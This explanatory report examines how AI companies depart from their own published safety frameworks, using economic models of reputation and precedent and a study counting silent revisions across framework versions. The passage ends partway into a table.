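# Exceptions to AI labs' own safety commitments and their effect on later compliance

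## What have AI labs promised, and what counts as an exception?

Twelve companies that develop advanced AI models have published safety frameworks. These policies describe how a company tests its models for catastrophic risks, how it decides when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if a model poses such risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The risks covered include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control.

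The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and companies have since rewritten some of them and fallen short of others. An exception is any departure from a published commitment. A three-day delay in a test and the removal of a promise to stop training both count, though they differ greatly in seriousness. An exception matters beyond its immediate effect on safety if it makes later exceptions more likely, at the same company or at a competitor. Testing whether that happens first requires knowing what the companies promised and who decides whether they kept those promises.

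### What a safety framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) is the standard comparison of the frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that works on tests of AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The December 2025 edition lists nine parts and how many of the twelve companies include each.

| Part of the framework | What the company sets out | Companies that include it |
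|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures that keep users from obtaining dangerous help | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will withhold a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
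| Full elicitation | Testing that brings out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the process, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the framework itself may change | 12 |

The weights in the second row are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model. Anyone who steals them can run the model and strip out its safeguards, so some rules apply even to models the company has never released. All twelve companies provide for changes to their framework, but only eight say when they would stop development.

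A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and its rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

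Companies differ a good deal in how much room they leave for judgement. xAI, the maker of Grok, said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, so an outsider with the test results could tell whether xAI had broken its rule. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind would accept a model if it judged that safeguards had brought the risk to an appropriate level. Two informed people could look at the same results and disagree on whether Google DeepMind had made an exception.

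### One commitment from trigger to consequence

Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments, in which a company commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying its plans if they are not. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one example in detail. Karnofsky helped develop the approach, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

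His trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In his notes, he describes this person as having a college education but no relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and says "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent.

Companies cannot test for this directly, because the experiment would involve making the weapon. They can run laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins, which are slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be near the trigger, but one that does well may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that companies act when tests show that the dangerous capability is close, before it is clearly present.

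The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to obtain the dangerous advice, which it can check by having a specialist team try. It may also store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get the weights. If it cannot meet both conditions, it should neither release nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as soon as the warning signs appear. A promise to stop training or releasing models if required safeguards are not ready is called a pause commitment, and it is the most expensive part of a framework to honour.

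Anthropic went through a version of these steps in 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company had not determined whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, but decided to apply them anyway. It installed filters that check prompts and answers in real time and block weapons-related material. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The company had started preparing early, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), because it expected near-future models to be increasingly likely to meet the threshold.

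The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several other developers acted similarly that year, releasing models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. These cases show that if-then commitments can work as designed when the safeguards are ready in time. They are weaker evidence about pause commitments, because Anthropic had its safeguards in place at launch and did not need to pause.

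### Who writes, judges and amends the promises

The companies' own frameworks are the most detailed of three layers of promise, and the other two involve governments.

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises, including to have experts test new models for dangerous behaviour before release, to protect unreleased weights and to report publicly on what models can and cannot do. Promises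 about particular models cover only those more powerful than anything then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. They set no danger threshold and accepted no duty to stop. They also did not agree on how the commitments could be amended or who would judge compliance. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted at the time that it was unclear who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

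The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further. Sixteen organisations signed at first and, by METR's count, four more joined later. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and assess for themselves whether a model has crossed one. They may also change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons. Unlike the White House text, the Seoul text has a rule for amendments, but neither gives an outside body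 the power to declare a breach.

Each company writes its own safety framework, makes decisions under it and approves changes to it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers that still had one in September 2026. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which can include accepting the remaining risk. Proposed changes to OpenAI's framework go through the same process. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, requires board approval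 and advice from outside experts before it raises a threshold. None of the amendment rules that METR quotes gives an outsider a veto.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes the labs' voluntary commitments as self-governance, the weakest of the six institutional designs he compared. He also describes them as what actually governs the most capable AI systems. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to the labs' safety frameworks and their revision, but each company still writes its own.

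### Four kinds of exception

A company can depart from a commitment in four ways. The real examples below all concern Anthropic because it keeps a public log of changes to its policy and in October 2024 listed several instances in which it had not met the letter of its own rules (Anthropic, 2023). They provide little evidence of how often other companies depart from their commitments.

- A waiver is a decision not to apply a commitment in one case while its text stays in force. A company would be granting itself a waiver if, for instance, it released a model without a required test and left the testing rule unchanged.
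- A revision is a change to the text of the commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.
- A missed deadline is a failure to do on time what the company promised. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had run out.
- A reinterpretation is a new or convenient reading of an unclear rule. Anthropic replaced the provisional tests that its policy specified without amending the policy first, although one could read the rule as requiring an amendment.

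One kind of exception, a missed deadline, can lead to another, a revision of the commitment. After the three-day delay, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying that haste lowers the quality of the tests. Under the new text, the same delay would not have been an exception.

Not all exceptions are public. Zhu offers a usable test for whether a company has announced a revision. He counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. He then asks whether someone who read only the company's own account of the new version would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the company has announced the change. If the account mentions the commitment, or the class it belongs to, but omits the direction or substance of the change, the change is partly announced. If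 the account does not identify the change even in general terms, the revision is silent. Calling a revision silent does not imply a motive, since the company may have overlooked the edit. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every textual change between two versions, lets readers find such edits themselves.

A company's written commitments and its practice can change separately. When Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, it promised less than before, but the amendment alone doesn't show whether it removed any locks or access controls. A company can also do less without changing its text. An escape clause is a condition, written in advance, under which a company may relax a commitment. Karnofsky suggested one that would apply if a developer without such commitments were close to building more capable models. This type, a competitor clause, allows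 a company to lower its safeguards without breaking or rewriting its commitments.

### What would count as a precedent effect

A precedent effect is a change in later compliance, or in expectations of it, caused by an earlier exception. It could affect three groups. Managers who have let one deadline slip may find the next easier to move. Rivals may decide that they can drop a similar rule without standing out. Outsiders, including regulators, the public and staff with no say in the decision, may stop relying on the promise. The people who make a silent revision know about it, but it cannot change the expectations of anyone who never notices it. Zhu adds that auditors who work only from the current text end up with every silent change built into their baseline.

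To show that an exception affected later conduct by setting a precedent, one must show that later compliance was worse than it would have been without the exception. A second exception is not enough, because both may have the same cause. For example, if careful tests take longer than three months, that alone explains both Anthropic's late result and its longer testing interval, and Anthropic might well have lengthened the interval even if its staff had rushed and finished on time.

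For larger commitments, competition is usually the common cause of both earlier and later exceptions. Karnofsky warned in 2024 against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he expected falling costs to bring in more competitors. A company that relaxes a rule under such pressure will probably face at least as much a year later, so it would be likely to make another exception even if nobody remembered the first.

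An if-then commitment requires little beyond testing until a model comes near the threshold, so a good early record may only mean that no model had come close. The science is also young, and Karnofsky expected that many evaluations and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. If they do, some revisions are corrections that a careful company ought to make. It is still fairer to judge a company against its original promise than against its latest text, because a looser rule is easier to keep.

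Some kinds of evidence could still separate the effect of precedent from that of continuing pressure. Managers might cite an earlier exception in internal documents as a reason for a new one. Compliance might stay poor after the original pressure had eased, or it might fall at a company that had made an exception but hold at one that faced the same market and had made none. Such comparisons are hard to find among twelve developers, only seven of which had published more than one labelled version of their framework when Zhu assembled his collection. An exception may also improve a company's later compliance if the company admits to it. After its 2024 review, Anthropic committed to improving how it tracked compliance.

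## Why would one exception change what people expect next?

Economists have mostly studied this question through monopolists and central banks. In their models from the 1970s and 1980s, an exception might matter because it can reveal what kind of organisation made the promise, or because it can leave that organisation with less to lose by making another exception. Lawyers, psychologists and sociologists have also described how an exception can weaken the rule itself or change the people who apply it. None of this work concerns AI companies, so any conclusions about them are inferences.

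### What an exception reveals

Outsiders cannot observe how much a company cares about its safety commitments, so they judge from its conduct. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out how such judgements form, using the example of a monopolist that faces possible competitors one after another. Each time a competitor enters its market, the monopolist can either start a price war, which loses money for both sides, or share the market. A price war looks worthwhile if it deters later competitors.

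The game theorist Reinhard Selten had shown that this reasoning fails when everyone knows the monopolist's costs and how many competitors there are. The monopolist gives way to the last competitor because there is nobody left to deter. The second-last competitor can work this out, so fighting it achieves nothing either, and the same logic applies to each earlier competitor. Kreps and Wilson showed that the reasoning can hold if competitors think there is a small chance that the monopolist profits from price wars. Even a monopolist that loses money in price wars then gains by acting as if it profits from them. In one version of the model, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten of them remain.

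In this model, giving way even once is "conclusive proof" that the monopolist is the ordinary type. Every later competitor then enters, and starting a price war at that point doesn't change their beliefs. Early fights also reveal nothing about the monopolist's type, because both types would fight while many competitors are still to come. Similarly, a company's clean record is weak evidence of commitment if a company with no real commitment would have had the same record.

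Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, applied the model to governments that promise low inflation. They used the public's doubt about whether the government means it to explain why attempts to lower inflation may lead to recessions. In Barro's 1986 model of the same type, an uncommitted policymaker passes for a committed one for a while and then defects. These models have some empirical support. King and Lu (2021), in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation*, found that American inflation between 1969 and 2005 is consistent with a model in which the public gradually learns whether its policymakers can commit, though other models may fit the same figures.

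An AI lab's exception rarely proves anything, since even a conscientious company will sometimes miss a deadline or correct a bad rule. A less strict version of the model allows for this. In this example, which uses invented numbers, observers think there is a 70 percent chance that a lab is committed, meaning that it will usually keep its promises even when doing so requires a real sacrifice. When a promise requires such a sacrifice, a committed lab makes an exception 20 percent of the time and an uncommitted lab 80 percent of the time. Observers therefore think there is a 62 percent chance (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) that the lab will keep its next promise that requires a sacrifice.

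Then the lab makes an exception. The probability that it is committed becomes

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

and expected compliance with the next costly promise drops to 42 percent. The size of the drop depends on how much more likely an uncommitted lab was to do the same thing, which varies with the circumstances.

| What observers see | How often a committed lab would do this | How often an uncommitted lab would do this | Chance that the lab is committed, afterwards | Expected later compliance |
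|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 70% | 62% |
| An ordinary exception | 20% | 80% | 37% | 42% |
| An exception during a visible shock | 50% | 80% | 59% | 56% |
| A hidden exception that comes to light | 5% | 60% | 16% | 30% |

After a visible shock, such as the sudden failure of the laboratory that runs an AI company's biological tests, even committed companies would often make an exception, so observers learn little from it about a company's commitment. Committed companies seldom hide their exceptions, so observers' confidence in later compliance falls most when they discover a hidden one.

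Unlike the monopolist, this lab can recover its reputation. After an ordinary exception, the chance that the lab is committed returns to exactly 70 percent once it keeps a promise that requires a sacrifice. After a hidden exception, it has to keep two such promises to get back to that level. Promises that require no sacrifice don't help, because any lab will keep them.

The example also shows how easily an observer could mistake the effect of the shock for the effect of the exception. The 56 percent in the table assumes that the shock passes. If it lasts, and committed labs go on making exceptions half the time, the shock alone lowers expected compliance from 62 to 41 percent before the lab does anything. The exception then lowers it only from 41 to 38 percent. Someone who compared the lab's conduct before and after would see a large decline, nearly all of it due to the shock.

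### When the promise is worth less to keep

An exception can matter even if nobody learns anything new about the company's character. The argument for this builds on a problem that *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and it would like people to believe that it will never pay for dams and levees. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is the best choice. People who foresee this build on the flood plain, and the government then builds the levees. Refusing to build them was the best plan when the government announced it, but it stopped being best after people had acted on their expectations. Economists call this time inconsistency. It can arise whenever policymakers choose what is best at each point, even if they are not "stupid or evil".

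A pause commitment is similar. A company may benefit early from promising to pause, for example if the promise attracts cautious staff or persuades legislators that they can wait. By the time a model reaches the capability threshold, the company has already had many of those benefits, and pausing would mostly be a disadvantage. Observers who understand this will trust the promise less from the beginning, even before any exception.

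Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked what could make a central bank keep a promise of low inflation if no law required it to. The bank can temporarily boost the economy by creating more inflation than people expect. But people then expect high inflation in the following period, which leaves the bank worse off. Barro and Gordon call the gain the "temptation" and the present value of the later loss the "enforcement". The bank keeps its promise only if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

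The same calculation works for a lab. Let *v* be what it is worth to the lab, in each period, to be believed. Let *d* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the lab values something next period compared with the same thing today. If an exception would cost the lab all its credibility for good, it stands to lose

*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv* / (1 − *d*)

and it will keep a promise only if doing so costs no more than this today. With *v* at 1 and *d* at 0.8, the limit is 4.

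Suppose a commitment turns out to cost 5, so the lab makes an exception. It feared losing all its credibility, but outsiders are more forgiving and it loses only half. With *v* now at 0.5, the limit is 2. A commitment that costs 3, which the lab would have kept before, is no longer worth keeping. The managers' values may not have changed, but they have less credibility left to protect. If they also conclude that another exception would lose them only half of what remains, the limit falls to 1.

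The result is just as sensitive to the discount factor. At a *d* of 0.5, the lab's limit is 1 even before any exception. Barro and Gordon expected inflation to rise in wartime because governments at war care less about later periods. A company that thought the competition for advanced AI would be settled within a few years would also care less about later periods, so its promises would be fragile whatever its record.

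How long outsiders stay suspicious matters too. The formula above assumes they never trust the lab again, which Barro and Gordon liken to "capital punishment". In their main model the suspicion lasts for one period, which would reduce the lab's original limit from 4 to 0.8. The ideal promise of zero inflation cannot hold under such brief suspicion. The best promise that can hold permits some inflation, which at a discount factor of 0.8 is one ninth of what there would be with no promise. Similarly, an AI company may gain credibility by replacing a very strict safety commitment with a more modest one. Whether it does depends on whether it would have kept the strict version, which outsiders can rarely know.

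These models allow many different outcomes, depending on how long the public is expected to punish a broken promise, and Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to choose between them. Rogoff (1986) argued in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* that nothing in the models ensures the good outcome, in response to economists who had concluded that reputation makes legal limits on central banks unnecessary. The models therefore show how an exception could weaken later compliance, but whether it does depends on how staff, customers and governments react.

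### Losing a clear line

Some exceptions weaken a rule even when everyone accepts that there was a good reason for them. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a discussion of how enemies at war observe limits they have never negotiated. A ban on all poison gas is easy to understand and coordinate on. A limit that allows some gas raises questions about how much, where, and against whom, and each side may answer them differently. Once one side has used a little gas, both sides have lost the obvious place to stop, because no particular small amount stands out the way "none" does.

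Some rules in safety frameworks depend on lines of this type, such as xAI's limit of 5 percent of restricted questions answered. If a company with such a limit released a model that answered 6 percent, it would struggle to justify withholding one that answered 7 percent. A framework that relies on the company's judgement has no such limit for an exception to weaken, but Kydland and Prescott favoured simple rules because they make a policymaker's departures obvious.

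How far the damage from a first exception spreads depends on how people describe it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Precedent" (1987) that anyone making a decision should consider which later cases people will treat as the same, which depends on the categories they use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a court that held a manufacturer liable to a woman who became ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if its maker was careless.

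Anthropic's three-day testing delay raises the same difficulty, because people could read it as a precedent for delays of a few days, for any missed testing deadline, or for setting aside any procedural rule that seems to get in the way of good work. The more specific a company is about why it made an exception, the harder it is for its own managers or another company to extend it to other cases. Courts keep precedents narrow through a method called distinguishing, in which a later court declines to follow a decision by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases. The new ruling must still be consistent with the result in the old one.

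No rule obliges an AI company to repeat an exception. An earlier exception gives its managers an argument for making another, but they are free to reject it. A court, by contrast, must follow or distinguish a binding precedent even if its judges think the earlier decision was wrong. Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that following precedent means overlooking even relevant differences between cases, in return for stability and predictability.

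Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, discusses Schauer's demanding test for whether precedent has any real force, which asks how often someone decides a case differently solely because of an earlier decision. By this standard, a manager who cites last year's exception when relaxing a rule has not necessarily been influenced by it, because she might have relaxed the rule anyway and used the exception only as an excuse.

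### Precedents inside the company

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that people control themselves by making personal rules, such as never drinking before dinner. One early drink does little harm, but the drinker takes it as a sign of how he will behave tomorrow. If he no longer expects to resist tomorrow, he has less reason to resist today, so his expectation helps cause the next lapse.

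The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole formally modeled this idea in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). People in their model do not reliably remember how strong their past motives were, so they judge their own willpower by what they did and, in effect, have a reputation with themselves. Fear of damaging that reputation helps them resist temptation, but it can also make them keep a rule when breaking it would be sensible. A lapse with a good excuse does less damage than one without, as in the example of the visible shock.

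Unlike a person who has forgotten her motives, a company has minutes, emails and test records, and the people who made an exception can usually explain it, though they may have left by the time the next decision comes up. The theory applies to a firm through its employees, who have to guess what their leaders will support. An engineer who has seen management waive a required test may spend less time preparing for the next one, or may not object when a colleague suggests skipping it. This is close to the inference in Kreps and Wilson's model, with the company's own staff as the observers. It suggests that a change of leadership could undo much of the effect, because employees would be guessing about different leaders.

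Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The joints in the shuttle's booster rockets relied on rubber rings to contain hot gas, and the design assumed the gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found damage to a ring. They analysed it, concluded there was still a margin of safety, and treated that amount of damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights caused more damage, the engineers repeated these steps. The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in the cold, but they could not persuade their managers to hold out for a delay.

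Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her main finding was that the engineers and managers had not knowingly broken the rules. They had mostly followed the official procedures for assessing risk, and in doing so had gradually redefined what counted as normal. Without anyone having to lose respect for the rules, they came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them.

Safe outcomes made further exceptions easier to accept, although they were weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of catastrophe, 24 flights in a row would be safe about 38 percent of the time. A lab that releases a model after an incomplete test and hears of no harm has similarly weak evidence, because the dangers that safety frameworks cover are supposed to be rare.

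Normalisation and honest correction can look alike from outside. Anthropic's longer testing interval fits Vaughan's pattern in that the company changed the rule to accommodate the departure. But its stated reason was that rushing makes tests worse, and whether that is true doesn't depend on what happened during the delay. It would be more worrying if a company justified a looser rule by saying that nothing went wrong the last time it broke the stricter one.

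### When an exception does little damage

An exception changes expectations most when people are unsure whether a lab is committed to its promises. In the earlier example, observers put the chance that the lab was committed at 70 percent. If they had put it at 5 percent, they would have expected the lab to keep its next costly promise 23 percent of the time before the exception and 21 percent after it. If they had put it at 99 percent, the exception would have lowered expected compliance only from 79 to 78 percent. A finding that expectations did not move after an exception could therefore mean that people already trusted the lab or that they already distrusted it, and one would need to know what they thought beforehand to tell which.

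A company can also say in advance when it will relax a commitment. Barro and Gordon show why this may be better than an inflexible rule. When the benefits of surprise inflation vary over time, the best policy is to accept some pain in ordinary periods to build credibility, and use it in emergencies such as wars. An exception in an emergency is then part of the policy people already expect. Kydland and Prescott similarly wanted rules to be slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations".

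A rule that allows exceptions in emergencies needs some way to stop every inconvenience from being treated as one. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) offers one answer. In its model, a government hands control of inflation to a central banker who is stricter than it is, but can still overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. After a small shock, overruling is not worth the penalty, so the strict policy stands. After a large shock, the government would accept the penalty, so the banker relaxes the policy just enough to avoid being overruled. The public gets strict policy most of the time and flexibility in a crisis. This works only if the penalty is above zero but not so high that the government would never accept it.

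Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made a related argument about trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments that sign these agreements do not know how much pressure they will later face to protect domestic industries. An escape clause lets a government suspend its obligations temporarily. Without one, a government might refuse to sign, or might abandon the agreement when the pressure became severe. But governments are always under some pressure, and they would use the clause constantly if it carried no penalty. Having to compensate trading partners, for example, limits its use to the occasions when they need it most.

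The lab example gives a rough range for the penalty for using an escape clause. A lab with a *v* of 1 and a *d* of 0.8 loses 4 if it breaks a promise outright. If it lost more than 4 by using the clause, it would do better to break the promise. If it lost nothing, it would use the clause whenever the commitment was inconvenient, so the promise would not constrain it. A penalty between these extremes might require the lab to publish the evidence for the exception and delay another product.

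Observers cannot infer from cost alone why the lab used the clause, so the trigger should be something they can check. If they can confirm that the stated condition has occurred, and committed and uncommitted labs would then be equally likely to use the clause, they have no reason to change their estimates. The chance that the lab is committed stays at 70 percent, and expected compliance stays at 62 percent. If they cannot check, an uncommitted lab can claim that the condition has occurred whenever it likes. Observers would then be right to treat the claim as an ordinary exception, and expected compliance would fall to 42 percent.

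The two safeguards can partly replace each other. Trading partners often cannot measure the political pressure on a foreign government, but they can see that it was willing to pay for an exception. A good trigger is hard to draft. A vague condition is easy to abuse, and a detailed one may be so complicated that only the company can tell whether it has been met. A competitor clause, for example, needs a trigger that outsiders can check, even though it depends on what a rival is doing in private.

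### What each mechanism predicts

These explanations can all be true at once, but they do not predict the same things.

| Mechanism | What should follow an exception | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about the company | Outsiders expect less of it, especially if it hid the exception, and trust returns if it keeps costly promises | Expectations fall by the same amount whatever the circumstances |
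| Less credibility to protect | The company gives up later commitments under weaker pressure than before | Later exceptions take as much pressure as the first, or more |
| Loss of a clear line | The limit keeps moving, even at a company that people still trust | The company adopts a new limit and keeps to it |
| Lower expectations among staff | Employees prepare less and object less, until new leaders convince them otherwise | Employees go on preparing and objecting as before |
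| Normalisation of deviance | Each departure becomes the new standard, and people stop calling it an exception | The company investigates the departure and returns to the old standard |
| Use of a well-designed escape clause | Expectations barely change, and the company resumes compliance when the trigger has passed | Outsiders react as they would to a broken promise |

Continuing competitive pressure would also lead to repeated exceptions and keep a limit moving. It does not explain why a company would give way under less pressure than before, or why outsiders would react more strongly to a hidden exception than to an open one. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to test how outsiders react, and can compare successive versions of a framework to see whether a limit has moved. Evidence that staff have stopped objecting, or no longer regard a departure as an exception, is mostly in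 internal records. In Challenger's case, investigators obtained those records only after the shuttle was lost.

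## How often do safety frameworks change, and how many changes are announced?

Companies published nineteen new versions of their safety frameworks between October 2024 and July 2026, according to the collection Zhu assembled for *Silent Revision*. By his dates, one came out in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten in the first seven months of 2026. Anthropic published eight of the nineteen, xAI four and Google DeepMind three. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver each revised their framework once. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had not issued a second version.

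The number of revisions is a poor guide to how much a company changed its framework. xAI altered one commitment in February 2025, ten days after publishing its first draft, while Anthropic made 86 material changes in version 3.0 a year later. Some revisions are also expected. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the company expects to revise the document significantly as AI and the science of managing its risks develop.

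Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but Meta made two material changes this way in March 2025. In one, it deleted words from its description of the models covered, so that the framework no longer applied to models that only match the best existing ones. People who downloaded version 1.1 a few weeks apart could therefore have different rules.

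### How many changes a reader could learn about

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of the revisions. He counted any statement committing a company to a practice, whether worded as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may", and treated a plain description of current practice as a firm commitment. For each commitment in the older version, he recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or relocated it to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. If a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, he counted it as weakened. He then looked for new commitments and classified every material change as announced, partly announced or silent.

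He calculates two rates. If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the company partly announced and *S* the number that were silent, then

strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate treats a partial announcement as no announcement, and the lenient rate gives the company credit for it.

For example, Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its framework. It announced 28, including the removal of its promise to pause unilaterally. It partly announced 31; for instance, it gave a new schedule for its risk reports but did not mention that it had dropped a rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training. It did not announce the other 27, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities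 that might need stronger safeguards. The strict rate is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67 percent, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 31 percent.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. These eight contained 392 material changes, for which the strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. Someone relying on the companies' own accounts would have learned what changed, and in which direction, for only about a third of the changes. Zhu has no similar figures for other regulated standards, so it is unclear whether this is unusually low.

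The other four revisions were all xAI's, and xAI published no account of them. Zhu leaves them out of both rates. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent. But he also leaves out revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, as it did for five of its eight. He checked one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. Without it, a reader would have missed one of the five and learned only the general subject of another. Even with the redline, readers had to work out which edits mattered and whether they loosened or tightened the rules.

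The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If one announced change is enough to count a whole section of a framework as announced, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. These lower figures are more useful to someone deciding which parts of a document to reread, and the higher ones to someone who depends on a particular commitment, such as an outside tester whose access it guarantees.

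Long explanations were sometimes incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but listed only three items. Across the eight revisions, companies that listed more items tended to have a lower strict rate (a rank correlation of −0.58), while word count was more weakly correlated with the strict rate (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship precisely.

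### How reliable the counts are

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass. He then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Afterward, he had Claude models repeat the coding and re-examined every row where they disagreed with him.

As a further check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. Zhu measured their agreement with his own codes using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it. Krippendorff considered 0.667 the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements about announcements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

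Despite this, the strict rate is fairly stable. On the sample, it was 58 percent by Zhu's codes and 52 and 55 percent by the two models' codes. The lenient rate is less stable. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mainly because he moved many changes from silent to partly announced. The same re-examination lowered the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent.

Using Claude to assess Anthropic's documents risks bias, but the results do not suggest that the models favored the company. According to the final codes, Anthropic weakened 88 percent of the existing commitments it changed, compared with 67 percent for the other companies. However, Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes himself, and only an independent human coder could test whether he and the models overlooked the same things.

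### Most changed commitments became weaker

Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75 percent). Excluding changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment, the share is 70 percent. These percentages cover only existing commitments that changed. Companies left about as many commitments unchanged as they weakened, and they added 173 new ones, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If additions count as changes, the 75 percent falls to 48 percent.

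Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The difference ran the same way within seven of the eight revisions that had an account, although in Anthropic's version 3.0 it was only two points. Zhu's counts allow a more detailed breakdown:

| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
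|---|---|---|---|
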